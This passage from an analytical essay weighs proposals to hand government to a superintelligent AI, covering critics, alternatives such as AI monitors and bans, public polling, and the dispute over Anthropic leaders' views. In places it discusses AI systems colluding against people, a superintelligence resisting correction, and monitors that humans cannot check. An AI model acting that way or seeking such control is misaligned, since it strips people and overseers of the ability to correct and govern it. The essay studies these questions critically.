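An obvious objection is that the argument is circular. Rost takes his requirements from theories about people governing people, so a ruler that people cannot understand was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same requirements, which suggests that he has not rigged them, but this only partly answers the objection because all of those institutions consist of humans. In his better reply, he accepts that a failure may reveal a gap in the theory instead of a fault in the proposal, and says that political philosophers have never had to explain what justification or control would mean between such unequal parties. A defender of AI government could agree and try to fill the gap, perhaps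 by basing legitimacy on results alone.

Rost considers a single system because it is the simplest case, and accepts that several might do better. Systems with different goals could check one another, which would remove the single point of failure and might stop any one of them from dominating people. But humans would have to be sure that the systems were not cooperating against them, and after the Hugging Face attack nobody can take that for granted. A group of rulers that people could not control would dominate them just as a single ruler would. Rost suggests that a workable proposal would need several systems and be limited to matters whose results people can judge.

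### Ball, Teslo and Mowshowitz

Other critics object more to the loss of human control than to how a superintelligence would govern. In the lecture that OpenAI published as *The Silent Consensus*, Ball considers several futures, including one in which machines think highly of people and make them rich. He objects to them all because humans stop being the main force in the world in every one. According to the Harvard Salient, his reason was that people built civilisation, so it should remain a "human conversation" even if AI systems join in.

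History alone is weak support for this claim, because people alive today inherited most of civilisation, and AI systems that learned from human writing arguably inherited some of it too. The Harvard Salient also objects that Ball gives virtue and value no role and so cannot explain why human control is worth defending. He may not need to explain this, since an adult is entitled to run her own life without first showing that she has a good plan for it, and the same may be true of humanity.

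His remedies raise a different problem, the concentration of control over AI. According to The Harvard Salient, he would have people stop creating the kinds of AI that could lead to this outcome, set clearer limits on AI's power, restrict information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. He prefers agreements and incentives to direct regulation, which he fears would drive development underground. The Harvard Salient objects that his approach would give a few companies a monopoly, presumably including Ball's employer. Davidson and colleagues also warn that exclusive access to the best AI is one route to a coup.

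Ball also wants countries to stop racing each other. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports a September post in which he asked whether he should envy another country for being quicker to build machines it cannot control either.

Teslo argues that even a handover to a benevolent AI would leave people with too little. An employee of a large AI company told her he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that rule by a benevolent AI was at least better than death. She replies that people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented. She also wonders how people would remain useful to one another if machines did all the work.

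Teslo is concerned with what people can do together, so a defender could not answer her just by saying that most people already have almost no influence over the direction of civilisation because each has one vote among millions. A nation of voters can end a war or change a constitution even though no single voter can. Her objection is strongest against an AI that arranges the world as it sees fit. It is weaker against Alexander's Parliament of Angels, where citizens can overrule their AI representatives, and weaker still against AI soldiers that only protect elections.

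The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also dislikes handing control to AI, but the only workable alternative he sees is not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, people must choose between building superintelligence and staying in charge. His claim covers only the plans he has seen, and he says he would welcome a better one.

### Alternatives to an AI ruler

The simplest alternative is to keep AI as an adviser, which avoids Estlund's objection because people still have the authority to decide. Revel and Pénigaud warn that officials and voters could rely on the system too much and start to treat its output as a ruling on what the public wants. A minister who approved whatever the AI suggested would be like Kokotajlo's child king. Officials would have to choose for themselves if they asked several systems to argue for different policies, but this would not help in an emergency that left no time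 for argument.

A narrow mandate that people can revoke, such as standing permission to disconnect infected computers, would handle emergencies better. Besides the pressure to widen the mandate, its main weakness is that people may become unable to use their right to revoke it. If a country let an AI run its power grid and dismissed the engineers who used to run it, switching off the AI would cut off the country's electricity. To avoid this, the country could keep the engineers and run the grid without the AI for a few weeks each year, but it would have to pay for skills that seemed unnecessary most of the time.

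The advantage of Barak's plan to have AI monitor other AI is that the monitors could work as fast as the systems they watched. But people would have to trust monitors they could not fully check, which Kokotajlo would count as handing off trust. The plan still lacks a way to limit AI progress, and Barak expects people to lose control quickly if AI development continues on its present path.

Miotti would prohibit superintelligence and let other AI development continue. He rejects slower development because it would lead to the same danger later. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, and wants them to pause progress on the algorithms behind leading models until security and alignment are ready. He also worries that a pause could fail because security at AI companies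 is weak, and somebody might steal a very powerful system, or the methods behind it, while the company delayed using it.

Theft would also threaten a ban, as would technical progress. Inspectors can verify a ban by controlling chips only while superintelligence requires large numbers of them. Suppose training a superintelligence would take 10²⁷ computing operations today, and better methods halved that figure every year. After ten years it would take about 10²⁴, which many more groups could manage and inspectors would find harder to notice. No government has yet passed such a ban either.

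Miotti says that his coalition of countries would not be a global regulator, but it would need the power to enforce the ban everywhere, including in countries that had never agreed to it. Estlund's question and Pettit's test would apply to the coalition too. People could contest it more easily than a superintelligence, because its members would be human governments whose reasoning they could follow and some of whose leaders they could vote out. They could also lift the ban if they decided it had been a mistake, whereas they might not be able to reverse a handover to a superintelligence that could resist correction.

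## What the public and AI developers say about handing over control

Estlund's question about who made the ruler boss would have a simple answer if most people had agreed to let an AI govern them. A widely reported poll from 2021 seems to come close to showing this. Researchers at IE University in Spain asked people how they would feel about replacing some members of parliament with an AI that had access to their data, and 51% of respondents in Europe were in favour.

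Other polls give a very different impression. The table compares IE University's results with polls conducted for two groups that campaign on the dangers of AI: ControlAI in Britain and the Future of Life Institute in the United States.

| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | About 2,500 adults in eight European countries | Letting an AI make important decisions about running the country | 25% in favour |
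| IE University, 2021 | 2,769 people in 11 countries | Fewer members of parliament, with an AI in their seats | 51% of Europeans and 75% of Chinese in favour; 60% of Americans against |
| IE University, 2024 | About 3,000 Europeans | An app that votes in elections on the user's behalf | 34% of people aged 18–34 would trust it, but only 9% of those 65 or over |
| ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Outlawing the development of AI that is smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
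| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |

Support for AI members of parliament varied greatly within Europe. About 66% of Spaniards and 59% of Italians liked the idea, while 69% of Britons opposed it. A European majority would therefore not mean that every country agreed.

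IE University's researchers changed both the question and the mix of countries between their 2019 and 2021 polls, so the apparent doubling of support for AI decision-making may not be a real increase. In Britain, support may not have risen. About 31% of Britons favoured AI decisions in 2019, and at most 31% can have supported AI members of parliament in 2021, since 69% opposed them.

The 2021 question also combined two proposals, having fewer politicians and bringing in an AI. The first already had support in Italy, where about 70% of voters in a 2020 referendum chose to cut the number of members of parliament from 945 to 600. Some of the Italians who told IE University they were in favour may have cared more about having fewer politicians than about the AI.

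### Distrust of politicians is not consent

Some people wanted someone other than politicians to make government decisions long before AI could. In a 1998 survey for their book *Stealth Democracy*, the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse found that about three in ten Americans thought government would run better if unelected experts made the decisions. A similar share said the same about successful business people.

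A poll that offers a choice between AI and present politicians shows only which of the two people prefer. A voter might most want an honest parliament, then AI members whom voters can remove, then the parliament she has now, and last an AI that nobody can remove. She would say yes to IE University's 2021 question and no to permanent rule by AI, without contradicting herself. None of the polls in the table asked about a ruler that people could never remove.

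Public support also depends on the task. In IE University's 2025 survey, 79% of respondents supported using AI to manage traffic, but 64% opposed using it to decide who gets parole.

The Collective Intelligence Project, the nonprofit that helped Anthropic consult Americans about Claude's principles, runs a repeated international survey called Global Dialogues, with about 1,000 people in each round. Participants have reported more trust in AI chatbots than in either their elected representatives or the companies that make the chatbots. A superintelligent ruler would probably come from one of those companies, so people's trust in today's chatbots may not extend to it.

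The campaign groups' polls also have weaknesses. Few people would say that developers should build something before it is safe, and the Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who might accept it later. Neither group asked who should govern. Opposing the building of a superintelligence implies opposing being ruled by one soon, but someone who expects it to exist anyway might still want it to govern well.

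All these polls predate the Hugging Face attack. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) mentions recent polls that found substantial public concern about AI and its data centres. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) calls handover "extremely unpopular", citing Teslo's essay *Building an Unpopular World*. That is probably right about a permanent handover, given how many people oppose even building superhuman AI. But concern about data centres doesn't show who people think should govern, and someone who dislikes AI companies could still want an AI to replace a few politicians.

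### The accusation against Anthropic

Developers could build an AI that governs even if most people objected, so developers' intentions matter even if few others share their opinions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that it is common at Anthropic to think people should let a superintelligent AI take over some of their decisions. Mills's unnamed sources also described a consensus among some employees that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it.

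These claims are weaker than the article's headline, which refers to "surrendering human free will". A person who wants AI to drive all cars favours giving up some decision-making power, but may not want an AI to run the country. Mowshowitz called the framing uncharitable because anyone who uses a coding agent already lets AI make some decisions.

Mills supported the report with several of Amodei's past remarks. In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, Amodei said that people would want to leave decisions to AI when lives or safety were at stake. That month he also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to the humans in them. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

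Most of these remarks concern particular kinds of work. A passage in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* comes closest to government, because deciding who gets what is a large part of politics. It imagines an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Amodei presented this as one possible future and suggested that the AI systems' judgement could derive from human values.

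An old internal Anthropic slide containing the words "utopia ruled by god in a box" became public during a lawsuit. Mills described it as a statement of Anthropic's vision for a better world. The newsletter Obsolete gives a fuller version, which it attributes to Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. There the words appear in brackets inside a question about what Anthropic's vision should be over the next 5, 10 and 15 years. They may have been a serious aim, a joke or a prompt for discussion. Mowshowitz, apparently discussing the same slide, dates it to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. The slide is fair evidence that a senior person had the idea in mind, but it doesn't reliably show what the company plans now.

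### Amodei's denial and the doubts about it

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to say he wanted people to surrender their free will. Besides objecting to trading legitimacy for efficiency, he said he had publicly defended many unpopular views and would have defended this one too if he held it. He also pointed out that he had written against AI companies seizing power, which by implication includes seizing it and giving it to their AI.

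He distinguished government by AI from the automation of tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he had mixed views. This distinction explains most of the remarks that Mills collected, but it fits less well with AI systems that distribute a whole economy's resources. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

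An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In a follow-up, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Axios repeated that people familiar with the company's discussions considered the belief common there. Both sides could be right, because a chief executive may disagree with many of his staff. His denial is good evidence of his own stated position but much weaker evidence of what his staff think.

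Williams does not believe even the narrower claim. He argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He adds that handover is a mainstream view in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has considerable influence at Anthropic. That influence makes the Axios report more plausible, but it is weak evidence of what Amodei himself believes. The same is true of other leaders' statements, unless he has endorsed them.

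Mowshowitz compared the denial with Amodei's public record, found them consistent, and reached the opposite conclusion. An interview from a year before the dispute supports him. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI. He could still hold a different view in private, but his critics need stronger evidence than has appeared so far to show that he does.

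It is more reasonable to question what he means by democratic control. Obsolete quotes a September interview in which CBS asked whether he would give up Anthropic's technology to the government. He said he would give it to the right combination of governments, then hesitated over "handing over" and suggested joint oversight, which would take years to set up. He has also said that powerful AI might arrive in 2027. If it does, AI companies would make many of the important decisions before any joint oversight existed, even if nobody at Anthropic wanted an AI to govern.

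### What the other developers say

Other prominent developers reject handing over control. According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, disavows what Ball calls the silent consensus, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants humans to retain control. Leike's position suggests that not everyone at Anthropic agrees with that consensus, though one researcher's view doesn't show how common agreement is there.

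Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He wanted technology that gave all humans more agency and thought this would probably require the whole industry to leave its default path. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted by the news site Common Dreams, objected that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that a cure for cancer was "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to give up all control over the future in return.

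These companies compete with Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public for the first time. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. Mowshowitz likewise suspects that the "top AI executives" in Mills' report mostly reflect OpenAI's messaging. Most of the public dislikes the idea of handing over control, so the rivals risk little by opposing it, though they may be sincere even if they also have a commercial motive.

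Commitments that require a sacrifice are more informative. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a new model so that safeguards could be improved. He also asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers use their latest models to train new ones, and for a government power to halt dangerous development temporarily. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. Their proposal is more relevant to whether a superintelligence should govern, since it would keep such a system from becoming far more capable than the people it might rule. But they had not yet set a limit, so their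 proposal was less definite than Anthropic's delay.

Companies may also hand over more control than their leaders want. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September and that each version directly speeds up work on the next. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" remarked that organisations, whatever their original goal, come to give more of themselves to AI because doing so has brought success. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants the government to require companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated. Such reports would reveal gradual transfers of decisions to AI that interviews with chief executives could miss.

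### How many AI safety researchers favour a handover

Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside the AI companies. The estimate is Teslo's personal impression, based mainly on conversations. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published *Handing over humanity* on 11 November.

Even a random sample of 50 people would be too small to support so narrow a range. If 35% of them favoured handover, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from 22% to 48%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 350 people. The people someone meets in San Francisco are also not a random sample of a community that includes academics and government researchers in other countries.

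A larger difficulty is deciding who counts as a supporter. The AI company employee who told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was better than death also said it was "not my preferred outcome". Ball made a similar distinction when he told Mills that the view was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, but that people did not always think it was good. A survey that asked only whether people "support handover" would combine those who hope for it with those who merely expect it. It would need to ask separately:

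- Do you expect AI systems to make most important public decisions eventually, and do you want them to?
- Would you give them only narrow tasks, such as stopping a cyberattack, or also decisions about laws and taxes?
- Would your answer change if people could never take the power back?
- What evidence of alignment would you require, and who would have to agree to the handover?
- What do you think would happen if people kept control?

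The last question would separate people who think AI rule is good from people who think every alternative is worse. Someone in the second group might change their mind if governments agreed on a workable ban.

A large survey is feasible. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts got answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, though only about 15% of those it contacted replied. Low response would be a particular problem here because, according to Ball, people usually voice the silent consensus "in whispers", if at all. Suppose 350 of 1,000 researchers favour handover, but only 20% of them reply, compared with 40% of the others. The survey would receive 70 answers in favour and 260 against, which would put support at 21% instead of the true 35%. Anonymity would help. The organisers could also make a special effort to reach a random sample of non-respondents and compare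 their answers with the rest.
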